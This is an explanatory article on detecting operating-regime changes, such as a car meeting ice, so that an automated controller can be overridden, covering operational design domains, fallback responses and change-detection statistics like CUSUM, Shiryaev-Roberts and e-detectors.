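# Detecting regime changes to override automated control in safety-critical systems

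## What regime changes and overrides are

An automated controller is a program or device that reads measurements and issues commands, often many times a second, without a person approving each one. Aircraft autopilots, insulin pumps and self-driving cars all depend on them. Engineers design a controller for certain conditions, and its commands can become dangerous when those conditions no longer hold. Many safety-critical systems (systems whose failure can injure or kill people) therefore have a second mechanism that monitors the conditions and takes decisions away from the controller when they change. The subject draws on statistics to determine how soon a change can be detected from noisy measurements, and on control engineering to provide a better response once it is detected. The system must complete both detection and response in the time the physical situation allows.

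### A car on a slippery road

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its controller computes how much to steer and brake from measurements of the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distance to whatever is ahead. It also needs the friction coefficient μ, which is the largest force the tyres can exert along the road divided by the weight on them. The designers have set μ to a constant 0.8, a reasonable value for dry asphalt. *muSync-GS* (2026), a method for generating driving video of hazardous roads, uses 0.8 to 1.0 for dry bare road and 0.20 to 0.25 for new snow.

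A car braking as hard as friction allows stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s on a dry road with μ = 0.8, that distance is about 25 m. If the road turns slippery and μ falls to 0.3, it grows to 68 m. With a broken-down lorry 50 m ahead, the car would stop about 25 m short of it on the dry road but hit it at roughly 10 m/s on the slippery one, even if it braked at once. A controller that still assumed μ = 0.8 would probably brake later. The radius of the tightest curve the tyres can hold at this speed grows by the same factor, from 51 m to 136 m.

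Dry road and slippery road are two *operating regimes*, sets of conditions under which the system's behaviour follows one stable pattern. A *regime change* is a lasting shift from one to another. It matters here when it breaks an assumption the controller relies on, which many changes don't. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case in a driving simulator, with one controller that kept μ at 0.8 whatever the surface. On an otherwise empty wet road (μ = 0.4), it completed all 18 runs, although grip was half the assumed value. On snow (μ = 0.2), it completed 6 of 18, all at the lowest speed on each of two routes, and left the lane in the rest. A controller that received the road surface from a camera-based model slowed before the bends and completed every run. The surface stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiment shows the effect of a wrong assumption but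 not how quickly a detector would catch a change during a drive.

Entering 0.3 from the start would limit the car to 12 m/s even on dry days, because it would have to be able to stop within 25 m at μ = 0.3. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) notes that, in formulas for a provably safe following distance, allowing for the worst case can restrict the vehicle severely, and that in some situations no setting guarantees safety. Current emergency-braking systems instead assume a dry road to avoid braking unnecessarily, according to *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026).

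A *learned controller*, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data, so the assumption may not appear as a number anywhere. If nearly all the training drives took place on dry roads, the network's steering and braking suit dry roads, but no engineer can find a line of code that specifies this.

### The operational design domain

A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its designers declare they have designed it for. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the usual definition, which comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE International. The definition covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For the car above, the domain might be the public roads of one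 city, by day, in temperatures above freezing.

Leaving the domain and changing regime are separate events. A car whose domain ends at the city limit leaves it on crossing that limit, even if the road is the same dry asphalt. The regime can also change while the car stays inside its domain. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for an automated car to break off its journey, and classes flash ice and local heavy rain as problems inside the domain. Declaring a domain is also not enough by itself, because a system may lack the means to detect that it has left, as *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Proma and colleagues, 2026) points out.

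Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the domain into micro-domains, such as dry, wet and icy, each with its own parameters. Where a proof is possible, an engineer can then prove that a following distance is safe within one micro-domain, assuming the car has switched to the right one. This simplifies the problem considerably, but all the uncertainty is now in whether the car has switched correctly, so it needs a detector to identify the current micro-domain.

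### Faults, odd readings and unfamiliar inputs

People use "anomaly" for nearly anything that might set off an alarm. Four kinds of event need separate names, because a detector built for one can miss another.

A regime change can occur without a component fault or an unusual sensor reading. For example, a car cruising at a steady 20 m/s on a straight road may meet black ice while all its parts are working. The road looks like asphalt, which is common in the training data. The wheel speeds also look ordinary, since tyres that exert little force on the road slip very little. Hariharan and colleagues attribute the failure of the usual friction estimators during cruising to this, because production sensors cannot resolve such small amounts of slip.

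A *component fault* is the failure of a part. If the car loses one of its two power supplies on a dry road, it steers and brakes exactly as before, so the regime is the same, but it no longer has a backup. Some faults also change the regime. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) describes a delivery drone whose motors and other actuators slowly degrade until a learned model of its motion becomes dangerously inaccurate.

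A *single anomalous reading* differs from the readings around it, and the series then returns to its earlier level. For example, a wheel's speed jumps for a tenth of a second when it crosses a wet leaf. No part has failed, the road is as dry as before, and the training data contain thousands of such jumps.

An *unfamiliar input* is one unlike the data on which a learned component was trained. For example, the car comes up behind a tractor towing a sailing boat. The road is dry, the camera works, and no frame stands out from the ones around it because the boat stays in view for half a minute, but the network that classifies vehicles may produce nonsense. Researchers often call such data "out-of-distribution", though Sinha and colleagues note that the term has no agreed precise definition. They distinguish two ideas that the term tends to conflate. In a *distribution shift*, the process that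 generates the data differs from the one that produced the training set. But a model can also fail on a rare input without any shift, because its finite training set held too few examples of it. A distribution shift is also not the same as a regime change. A car trained in Arizona and sold in Norway may face shifted data from the start of a drive, without anything changing along the way.

The cases are hard to distinguish at first. The first odd wheel speed on a slippery road looks much like the one in the leaf example, and the controller needs more readings to tell them apart. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 20 m for each second it spends collecting them.

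### From measurement to outcome

A safe outcome on ice depends on a measurement, a detector, an alarm, an override and the override's effect. Even the measurement is difficult. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard sensors cannot measure tyre-road friction directly. Software has to infer it from the way the car moves. Hindsight helps a lot. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) presents a method that processes a recorded drive afterwards and outperforms common online estimators, but a detector has to decide with the data so far. Estimators that work from the car's own motion also identify a surface only once it is under the wheels, which Yang and colleagues consider too late for a driver-like response.

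A *detector* is a rule that turns incoming measurements into an alarm or no alarm at each moment. Hariharan and colleagues built one for a production car. Every tenth of a second, it computes four quantities from a window of the last four seconds of signals, including the ratio of driven to undriven wheel speeds and the size of rapid changes in slip. An ensemble of decision trees then classifies the window as "grip" (dry or damp) or "slip" (snow or ice). The output is smoothed over the latest 30 results, with an expected delay of around 3 seconds, or 60 m for the car in the example. On test data, the trees classified 98% of the grip windows and 92% of the slip windows correctly. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because overlapping windows from the same drive could land in both the training and the test set, and the data excluded transitions between surfaces, which a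 regime-change detector is meant to find.

An *override* takes a decision away from the automated controller and gives it to a person or another system. An alarm has to lead to an override to change the car's motion. The override can also go wrong. For example, full braking in a bend may put the car in the ditch even if it is ordered in time.

### What an override can do

The mildest response is *reduced operation*. The car keeps driving, but at a lower speed and with a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, so the override restricts the automated controller's choice of speed but not its steering. This is usually the least disruptive response to a slippery road. It does little for a car whose camera has failed, because slowing down does not restore the camera's view of the road.

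A *fallback controller* is a simpler, better-verified controller that takes over completely. For the car, it could be a program that holds the lane and brakes gently enough for a surface with μ = 0.3. A fallback controller can succeed only from certain states, which make up its *recoverable set*. At 20 m/s on a straight road, the car is inside that set if the lorry is 100 m ahead. At 50 m it is outside, and even a well-written program would fail.

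Whether a stop is safe depends on the vehicle and where it is. Regulations for automated cars require a "minimal risk manoeuvre" that ends in a "minimal risk condition", which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Kröger and Brettin, as well as Brettin and colleagues, insist that this condition need not be safe, only the least bad state to be in at that moment. Stopping suits a car park, but on a fast road it risks a collision from behind. Brettin and colleagues report an earlier simulation in which straight-line braking on an urban road, with another vehicle following, came out as unsafe under their assumptions. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. A drone can land, but Sinha and colleagues note that it might land on a busy road. Ships can attempt a crash stop, which Vázquez and colleagues simulated for an autonomous vessel. Their method met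 its safety requirements in 14 of 20 disturbed scenarios, though one requirement was only that the probability of a near-collision over the next 50 situations stay below 95%.

*Escalation* passes the decision to a person. People can make sense of situations that no designer foresaw, but they need time, information and a working connection. According to Kröger and Brettin, a remote operator faces incomplete data, sudden heavy demand after a long stretch with little to do, and possibly several vehicles at once. They judge errors rather likely in these conditions. Brettin and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a remote operator is steering a car through a construction site outside its domain and the radio link fails halfway. The operator has lost control and the automation is in conditions it was not built for, so neither may be able to bring the car to a proper stop.

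Different changes therefore call for different responses. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about faults, since some allow degraded driving while others require the vehicle to stop. *2.6.2 Defining safe system response to changes*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, agrees that handing control to an operator is the safest response to some changes but unsafe for others. Its "practical guidance" section on how to choose is marked "To be determined".

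A system can avoid the choice by using several responses in order of severity. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes narrowing the permitted actions when a limit is breached, switching to a conservative policy if breaches persist, and requiring a person's authorisation if a high-risk state lasts. The article argues for this design but does not test it. On the slippery road, the last step would come far too late, because the car covers 68 m in under three and a half seconds, before anyone could authorise a response.

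### False alarms, late alarms and the threshold

A *false alarm* is an alarm when no relevant regime change has happened. Its harm depends on the response it triggers. Slowing to 15 m/s needlessly annoys the passengers, but stopping needlessly on a motorway can kill them. The usual measure is the *average run length*, the mean time from the start of monitoring to the first false alarm when nothing changes. This time can be short even when the error rate is low. The decision trees misjudged 2% of windows on dry road, and a detector with that error rate that checks ten windows a second would give about 720 wrong verdicts an hour. Smoothing will remove many of them, but nobody can tell how many from the published results, because Hariharan and colleagues did not measure false alarms per drive.

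*Detection delay* is the time from the regime change to the alarm. The *deadline* is the latest time after the change at which an alarm can still lead to a safe outcome. It depends on the speed, the obstacle and the response, and can be calculated using the theory of fallback switching. A *missed detection* is a relevant regime change that triggers no alarm by the deadline, even if an alarm follows later.

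Now suppose that the car's detector raises an alarm once k of the last 30 windows look slippery, with a new window every tenth of a second, and that the deadline is 2 seconds. With k = 5, the alarm can come after half a second, or 10 m. But half a second of rough concrete may also look slippery, and the car would then brake unnecessarily. Raising k to 25 prevents that false alarm, but then no alarm can come before 2.5 seconds, or 50 m. That is past the deadline, so every sudden change to ice becomes a missed detection. A thin frost that makes only 18 windows in 30 look slippery would raise an alarm with k = 5 but might never raise one with k = 25. Values of k in between reduce one kind of error but increase the other, at a rate that can be calculated using detection theory.

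Only better information improves both at once. A camera can classify the road before the wheels reach it. Yang and colleagues trained a model that identified the surface correctly in 99.4% of test images, taking 1.2 seconds for each. But the test images came from the same simulator as the training images, and the camera would lose its advantage on black ice that looks like plain asphalt.

Evidence on how well detection and overrides work comes from several sources. Mathematical theory sets limits that no detector can beat, as long as the theory's assumptions about the data hold. Tests on learned controllers, many of them in simulation, show how particular monitors perform on the changes the experimenters chose to include. Experiments with human operators measure how quickly and how well people take over, although participants may expect trouble more than everyday drivers do. Records of deployed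 systems count real alarms under real conditions, but they don't show what would have happened without the override. Accident investigations can trace how a single failure unfolded, but they can't give a failure rate, because investigators seldom examine overrides that work.

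## Theory of detection speed and false alarms

A rule that counts slippery-looking windows out of 30 treats each window as a yes or no. But one reading can be slightly more typical of ice than of dry road and another far more typical, and a detector that uses this difference can reach the same false-alarm rate with less delay. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1920s and now call it *quickest change detection*. In their basic model, independent readings X₁, X₂, X₃, ... arrive one at a time. The readings have probability density f₀ until some unknown moment and f₁ from then on.

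Suppose each of the car's readings measures wheel slip, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a dry road. On ice, assume the mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation stays the same, with both distributions normal. (Choosing which signal to monitor belongs to the theory of detecting failed assumptions.) About three in ten dry-road readings would be more likely on ice than on a dry road, so a single reading is rarely enough to tell which surface the car is on.

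### The log-likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of a reading x is f₁(x)/f₀(x), or how many times as probable that reading is on ice as on a dry road. Its natural logarithm, l(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), is positive for readings more typical of ice and negative for readings more typical of a dry road. The logarithms for independent readings can be added to combine their evidence. For the car, the formula for the normal density gives l(x) = x − 0.5, so a reading of 2.1 counts +1.6 towards ice, 0.2 counts −0.3, and 0.5 counts 0.

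The average of l(x) on ice is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of f₁ from f₀:

D = ∫ f₁(x) log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx

D is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. When the mean of a normal distribution shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2, which is 0.5 for the car. On a dry road the average of l(x) is negative, here −0.5. A running total of l(x) therefore drifts down on a dry road and up on ice, and a detector has to identify when the drift changes from down to up.

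### The Shewhart, CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts rules

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the subject to Walter Shewhart's control charts for factory production. This oldest rule raises an alarm the first time a measurement falls outside set limits. It uses only the current reading and keeps no running total, so on a dry road each reading has the same small probability p of setting off a false alarm, and the average run length is 1/p readings.

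Suppose the car takes 100 readings a second and its designers accept one false alarm per 10,000 hours, or one per 3.6 billion readings. The Shewhart limit then has to be about 6.2. On ice, a reading has to land 5.2 standard deviations above its new mean to cross that limit. This happens about once in 10 million readings, so the average wait for the alarm would be 28 hours. The rule detects large changes much faster. If ice raised the mean by 6 standard deviations, the average wait would be between two and three readings.

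The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, in 1954 to make use of the earlier readings. It updates one number after each reading, starting from W₀ = 0:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + l(Xₙ))

CUSUM raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold h. Evidence for ice raises Wₙ and evidence for a dry road lowers it, but never below zero. Without that floor, an hour of dry driving would lower the total to about −180,000, and evidence for ice would have to raise it from there to h before an alarm. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain the same recursion differently in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. They sum l(x) from each possible start of the change to the present and take the largest total. CUSUM therefore estimates when the change happened as it runs.

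The Shiryaev-Roberts rule adds up the likelihood ratios for all the possible starting moments instead of taking the largest. It also needs only one stored number, starting from R₀ = 0:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ)

The Shiryaev-Roberts rule grew out of a Bayesian version of the problem, in which Albert Shiryaev assumed a known probability distribution for the time of the change. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that the rule is the limit of his solution as the probability of a change at any given reading goes to zero. The table below shows the results of both recursions on seven made-up readings, with the ice starting at reading 4.

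| Reading | Surface | x | l(x) | CUSUM, Wₙ | Shiryaev-Roberts, Rₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | dry | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | dry | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | ice | 1.6 | +1.1 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| 5 | ice | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| 6 | ice | 2.1 | +1.6 | 2.4 | 32.0 |
| 7 | ice | 1.3 | +0.8 | 3.2 | 73.4 |

At reading 2 an ordinary fluctuation lifts W to 0.4, and at reading 3 the sum would be −0.8, so W returns to zero. At reading 5 the car is on ice but the reading looks dry, and W falls by only 0.3. With a threshold of 3, CUSUM raises its alarm at reading 7. The matching threshold for Shiryaev-Roberts is e³, about 20, which R passes at reading 6. Because a sum of positive terms is never smaller than its largest term, Shiryaev-Roberts never raises its alarm later than CUSUM when the thresholds match. This is true on a dry road as well as on ice,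 so its speed doesn't make it the better rule, because it also gives more false alarms.

Both thresholds guarantee an average run length of at least 20 readings, or a fifth of a second, which is too short to be useful in a car. One false alarm per 10,000 hours requires a CUSUM threshold of log(3.6 billion), about 22.

### The delay law

Page showed that CUSUM worked well but did not prove that it was the best rule. Such a proof needs a definition of "best", which is hard to give because no rule has the shortest average delay for every possible moment of change. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a rule by its worst-case delay, meaning the average delay when the moment of change and the readings before it are those that make detection slowest. The best rule is then the one with the smallest worst-case delay among all rules that have at least a required average run length. *Beyond boundaries*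 (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes how Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to this minimum.

Lorden's argument starts from a simpler test that adds up l(x) from zero and stops if the total reaches h. If the road stays dry forever, the probability that this test ever stops is at most e^(−h). The combined rule starts a fresh copy of the test at every reading and raises an alarm as soon as any copy stops. This rule is CUSUM, because W is the largest total among all the copies. Lorden proved that its average run length is at least e^h, and that its average delay is no longer than that of a single copy started at the moment of the change. Such a copy gains D per reading on average, so it needs about h/D readings to reach h. Lorden also showed that no rule with the same average run length has a shorter average delay, to a first approximation that improves as false alarms become rarer.

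In 1986 George Moustakides proved without approximation that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay for any required average run length, provided its threshold is set to give that run length. Xie and colleagues note that this holds for a version of CUSUM that treats negative totals slightly differently. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai showed that the lower limit on delay still holds under a milder criterion, due to Moshe Pollak, which averages over the earlier readings instead of assuming the worst ones. He also showed that it holds for readings that depend on one another, with a different rate in place of D.

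Together these results give a simple law:

average delay ≈ log(average run length) / D = |log(false-alarm rate)| / D

Here the delay and the run length are both measured in readings, and the false-alarm rate is false alarms per reading. For the car at 20 m/s with 100 independent readings a second, the law gives the following delays.

| Shift on ice | One false alarm per 10 hours | One false alarm per 10,000 hours |
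|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation (D = 0.5) | 30 readings, 0.30 s, 6 m | 44 readings, 0.44 s, 9 m |
| ½ standard deviation (D = 0.125) | 121 readings, 1.2 s, 24 m | 176 readings, 1.8 s, 35 m |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds only 14 readings to the delay for the larger shift, or fewer than five for each factor of ten. A weak signal adds much more delay, because halving the shift quadruples it. An engineer with a choice would usually do better to find a signal that separates ice from dry road more clearly than to accept more false alarms.

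The figures are approximations even if every assumption holds. A running total jumps past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it, and the average overshoot, divided by D, adds to the delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that this overshoot settles at a constant as the threshold rises, so it makes up a smaller share of the delay when false alarms are rare. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues with a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, the delay grew with the logarithm of the average run length at close to the predicted rate.

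Assuming that the readings are independent is a much bigger assumption. Slip readings a hundredth of a second apart come from almost the same patch of road, with the same tyres and steering input, so a high reading tends to follow a high reading. Suppose each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further step. In Lai's version of the law, the information per reading then falls to a third, and the 44 readings become 132. With a correlation of 0.9, they become more than 800, or over 8 seconds.

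These delays also assume that the designers know about the correlation and allow for it. If they treat the readings as independent and leave the threshold at 22, the delay stays short, but chance runs of high readings push W over the threshold far more often. With a correlation of 0.5, a rough calculation gives a false alarm every few minutes instead of every 10,000 hours. Taking more readings per second may therefore help very little, since the extra readings mostly repeat information already in the others.

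### Detection before a deadline

The law gives the average delay, but not how often a car that has to brake within 2 seconds will detect the change in time. For the shift of half a standard deviation, with one false alarm per 10,000 hours, the average delay of 1.8 seconds is within the deadline. By the deadline the car has taken 200 readings on ice, and their total has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 7. The total is below the threshold of 22 in about a third of cases. In a few of those it will have crossed the threshold earlier and fallen back, so roughly three changes in ten are missed. Accepting one false alarm per 10 hours lowers the threshold to 15 and the missed share to about 6%.

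Individual delays can differ greatly from the average. Xie and colleagues show a simulated run with a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, in which CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised its alarm 60 readings after the change, whereas dividing the threshold by D gives an estimate of 400. With a threshold of 1, the same run produced a false alarm long before the change. Veeravalli and Banerjee show a run with a shift of the same size in which Shiryaev's Bayesian rule, which uses a different kind of threshold, took about 500 readings.

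A rule can also reduce the average delay without detecting more changes in time. It might cut some delays from 10 seconds to 5, when both are far too late for the car, or others from 0.4 seconds to 0.2, when both are early enough. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (Tartakovsky, Berenkov et al., 2021) argues that where a safety-critical system has a required time-to-alert, the designer should maximise the probability of detection within that time. Aircraft navigation already has requirements in this form. They specify a time-to-alert, a worst-case probability of missed detection and a worst-case probability of a false alarm during a given period.

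The resulting problem is harder than Lorden's. For a fixed window of more than one reading, Tartakovsky and colleagues describe it as very difficult and still open. They solved a version with a window of random length, which has the same probability of ending at every reading. The best rule for that version is CUSUM with a fixed amount subtracted at each step, so evidence counts for less as it ages.

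Their simulations compared the modified CUSUM with a plain moving sum of recent log-likelihood ratios, allowing a false-alarm probability of one in a thousand over any 20 readings. With a shift of 2 standard deviations and an average window of 20 readings, the modified CUSUM detected 78% of changes in time and the moving sum 64%. With an average window of 5 readings, the figures were 37% and 35%. When the window had a fixed, known length, the moving sum did better. A car's deadline, which depends on its speed and the obstacle ahead, is closer to this fixed case. Designers also don't need to guess the size of a shift in the mean to use the moving sum.

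*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) studies detection within a fixed window. An alarm succeeds if it comes within the first ξ readings after the change, and all successes count equally. When ξ = 1, the Shewhart rule is exactly optimal, as Moustakides had shown. Earlier readings don't help in this case, because if any of them had come after the change without raising an alarm, the change would already have been missed.

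For longer windows, the same reasoning leads to a shortened Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which includes only the possible change times for which an alarm now would still be in time. If Lₙ is the likelihood ratio of reading n, the statistic for a two-reading window is Lₙ + LₙLₙ₋₁. The first term is for a change that began at reading n, and the second is for a change that began at the previous reading. The threshold depends on the latest likelihood ratios, because strong evidence now also makes it more worthwhile to wait for one more reading.

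Tajer and Heydari proved that this rule is exactly optimal for an average criterion, the probability of catching a change that begins at a random moment while the detector is running. In an earlier conference paper, they stated that the rule also achieves the best possible worst-case performance for windows of two or more readings, but in their 2026 paper they claim only an upper limit on worst-case performance.

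The gain over older rules depends on how strict the false-alarm limit is. Tajer and Heydari simulated a shift of one standard deviation with a two-reading window and recorded the lowest success rate across several change times.

| Rule | Average run length near 20 | Average run length near 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened Shiryaev-Roberts | 46% | 19% |
| Shewhart | 45% | 18% |
| CUSUM | 43% | 10% |
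| Shiryaev-Roberts | not given | 2% |

CUSUM, which is optimal for average delay, does badly here because two readings rarely raise W from zero to a high threshold. With another pair of distributions in the same paper, no reading's likelihood ratio could exceed 5, so W could gain at most 3.2 in two readings. With any threshold above that, CUSUM missed every change that came early in the run.

All these average run lengths are far too short for a car, at most a second's worth of readings. The varying threshold also takes a lot of computation. Tajer and Heydari consider it practical for windows of two and perhaps three readings, but a 2-second deadline at 100 readings a second means a window of 200.

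For long windows, the paper shows that if the window exceeds log(average run length)/D by a fixed proportion, the shortened statistic with an ordinary constant threshold succeeds with a probability that approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer. This scale, which is also the average delay in the delay law, therefore separates comfortable deadlines from tight ones. For a shift of one standard deviation the scale is 44 readings, so a deadline of 200 is more than four times as long and missed detections are negligible. For half a standard deviation the scale is 176, and with a deadline only slightly longer than that, three in ten changes are still missed, as calculated above. Tajer and Heydari also found in simulations that success rates rose only slowly when the window was slightly longer than this scale. They assume known distributions and independent readings throughout, so correlation between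 readings would lengthen the scale as well.

### When average run length misleads

Average run length is a mean, so detectors with very different patterns of false alarms can have the same average run length. Suppose a car's detector restarts with every journey. If it has a 10% probability of a false alarm in the first minute and otherwise stays silent for 11,000 hours, its average run length is about 10,000 hours. But a commuter who makes two journeys a day would get a false alarm every five days on average, because each journey restarts the detector. With a detector that has the same average run length but is equally likely to give a false alarm at any time, the same commuter could drive for decades without one.

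Tartakovsky and colleagues argue that average run length is a sensible measure when the time to the first false alarm follows a geometric distribution, like the number of rolls needed to get a six on a die, or something close to it. CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts behave this way in the long run. For other rules, a long average run length does not guarantee a small probability of a false alarm in any given minute. Tartakovsky and colleagues say they don't know whether the distribution is close to geometric for moving sums, which include the rule that counts slippery windows out of 30. They therefore limit the highest probability of a false alarm in any window of a given length, provided there has been none before it. This requirement is stricter than a limit on average run length and closer to what a passenger would notice.

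Some designs deliberately accept early false alarms. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) mentions "fast-initial-response" charts, which trade later behaviour for a quicker response at start-up. That could make sense for a car parked overnight in freezing weather. The average run length alone would not reveal this trade, so designers would also have to report the probability of a false alarm per journey.

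### Unknown conditions after the change

Everything so far assumes that the designers know f₀ and f₁. They may know the dry road fairly well, but ice, wet leaves and spilled diesel shift the readings by different amounts. A wrong guess about the shift can delay the alarm. Suppose the designers build CUSUM for a shift of one standard deviation, and the real shift is half that. Each reading then adds x − 0.5 to W, and the average of x is 0.5, so W has no upward drift. It reaches the threshold only by chance, which takes around 500 readings, or 5 seconds. A CUSUM built for the right shift would have needed 176. If the shift is even smaller, W drifts downwards and an alarm may never come in practice. Underestimating the shift is less serious. If the real shift is two standard deviations, the same CUSUM takes about 15 readings and the ideal one 11.

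The *generalised likelihood ratio* replaces the guess with an estimate. After each reading, the detector considers every possible starting time and every shift size above some minimum, and uses the combination that fits the readings best. With so many combinations, one is more likely to fit well by chance on a dry road, so the threshold has to be higher.

The increase follows from an inequality by Lorden that Bartroff and Tartakovsky reproduce. The probability that a single test of this kind ever stops on a dry road is at most e^(−h)(1 + h/D₁), where D₁ is the divergence for the smallest shift of interest. If that shift is half a standard deviation and one false alarm is allowed per 10,000 hours, h must rise from 22 to 27.4. The average delay then grows from 44 readings to 55 for a shift of one standard deviation, and from 176 to 219 for half a standard deviation. Bartroff and Tartakovsky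 say the inequality is usually too pessimistic and give an approximation that replaces the factor (1 + h/D₁) with a constant times √h. If that constant is close to 1, the delays are about 47 and 189 readings, but the approximation does not guarantee the average run length. Even the pessimistic delays are far shorter than the 500 readings that a wrong guess can cause.

Computing time is a more awkward problem, because the generalised rule generally has no recursion like CUSUM's, as Xie and colleagues point out. After an hour of driving there are 360,000 possible starting moments, and the detector would have to reconsider them all a hundred times a second. The usual remedy is to consider only recent starting moments, and with a well-chosen window the rule keeps its first-order optimality in certain cases. For the car, a window of a few hundred readings would cover the delays above. Lorden and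 Pollak later proposed an alternative that needs less computation. It estimates the shift from the readings up to the previous one and then treats that estimate as known.

### Unknown conditions before the change

The generalised likelihood ratio still needs f₀, the distribution of readings on a dry road, which varies between roads and cars. Old concrete, fresh asphalt, worn tyres and a loaded boot all change the readings without making the road slippery. An *e-detector* controls false alarms for a whole class of dry-road distributions at once. Ramdas defines it as a quantity Mₙ that starts at zero and never becomes negative. Under every distribution in the class, and whatever rule an observer uses to decide when to stop, the average value of Mₙ at that moment must be no more than the average number of readings taken. Raising an alarm when Mₙ reaches b then guarantees an average run length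 of at least b readings.

The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic meets this condition when f₀ is known. On a dry road the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1, so the average of Rₙ, given the earlier readings, is Rₙ₋₁ + 1. The argument also works if the likelihood ratio is replaced by any non-negative factor whose average is at most 1 on every dry road in the class.

E-detectors also avoid the problem raised earlier with average run length. Ramdas shows that their probability of a false alarm within the first t readings is at most t/b. With b set at 3.6 billion readings, the probability of a false alarm during a one-hour journey is at most 1 in 10,000, which rules out the detector with a burst of alarms in the first minute. The same bound applies to CUSUM with a threshold of log b when f₀ is known, because CUSUM never raises an alarm before the matching Shiryaev-Roberts rule.

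The added delay depends on how large the class is. Suppose the car computes a slip score x that is never negative, and the designers are sure only that its average on any dry road is at most 0.2. The factor x/0.2 then averages at most 1 on every dry road, so they can use it in place of the likelihood ratio in the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion. If scores on ice are roughly normal with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the logarithm of the factor averages about 0.39. This average replaces D in the delay law, so for one false alarm per 10,000 hours the average delay is about 56 readings.

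If designers knew that dry-road scores were normal around 0.2 with the same standard deviation of 0.05, D would be 2 and the delay would be 11 readings. The e-detector takes about five times as long, and this ratio does not shrink as false alarms become rarer, whereas the relative extra delay of the generalised likelihood ratio does. But the e-detector's false-alarm guarantee still holds if the designers are wrong about the standard deviation. If scores on some dry road still averaged 0.2 but had a standard deviation of 0.1, a CUSUM designed for 0.05 would raise several false alarms a minute.

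## Theory of detecting failed assumptions

The delay law gives the average delay once a designer has chosen a signal to monitor. Most signals in a car are poor choices because they change with ordinary driving. Speed, steering angle and wheel slip vary with every bend and hill, so an alarm on one of them may only mean that the car has reached a hill. The signal has to depend on the controller's assumptions and little else for an alarm to show that those assumptions have failed.

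### Residuals and the chi-square test

A *residual* is a measured value minus the value a model predicted. If the detector uses the same model as the controller, the residuals stay near zero while the model's assumptions hold, whether the car is turning, braking or cruising. Large residuals mean the controller is also using wrong predictions.

Suppose the car brakes in a gentle bend at 20 m/s. Its model, with μ = 0.8, predicts a deceleration of 2.8 m/s² and a yaw rate (how fast the car turns about its vertical axis) of 0.13 rad/s. The sensors measure 1.8 m/s² and 0.11 rad/s. On dry roads the prediction errors have standard deviations of 0.4 m/s² and 0.01 rad/s, so the two residuals are 2.5 and 2 standard deviations from zero. The *chi-square test* adds the squares of these numbers, 6.25 and 4, to get 10.25. If the errors are normal and independent of each other, the sum exceeds 9.21 on only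 1% of dry-road readings, so a test with that threshold raises an alarm. Neither residual alone would raise an alarm at the 1% level, because the limit for a single squared residual is 6.63.

At 100 readings a second, a limit that 1% of readings exceed when nothing is wrong gives an average of one false alarm every second. Reducing this to one false alarm per 10,000 hours requires a limit of 44, which a single reading on ice may never reach. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) first averages the residuals over a window, then multiplies the resulting statistic by the number of readings in the window. If the residuals above were the average of five consecutive readings, the statistic would be 51, above the limit of 44. The limits assume that errors are normally distributed and independent over time. Where they are not,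 the paper recommends setting the limits from recorded data.

A limit of three standard deviations contains 99.7% of ordinary readings, so its false-alarm rate is 0.3%. The share of real changes that cross the limit depends on their size, and a change that shifts the residual by one standard deviation crosses it on about 2% of readings. Some descriptions overstate how well these limits detect changes. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), for example, gives the 99.7% as a "detection probability".

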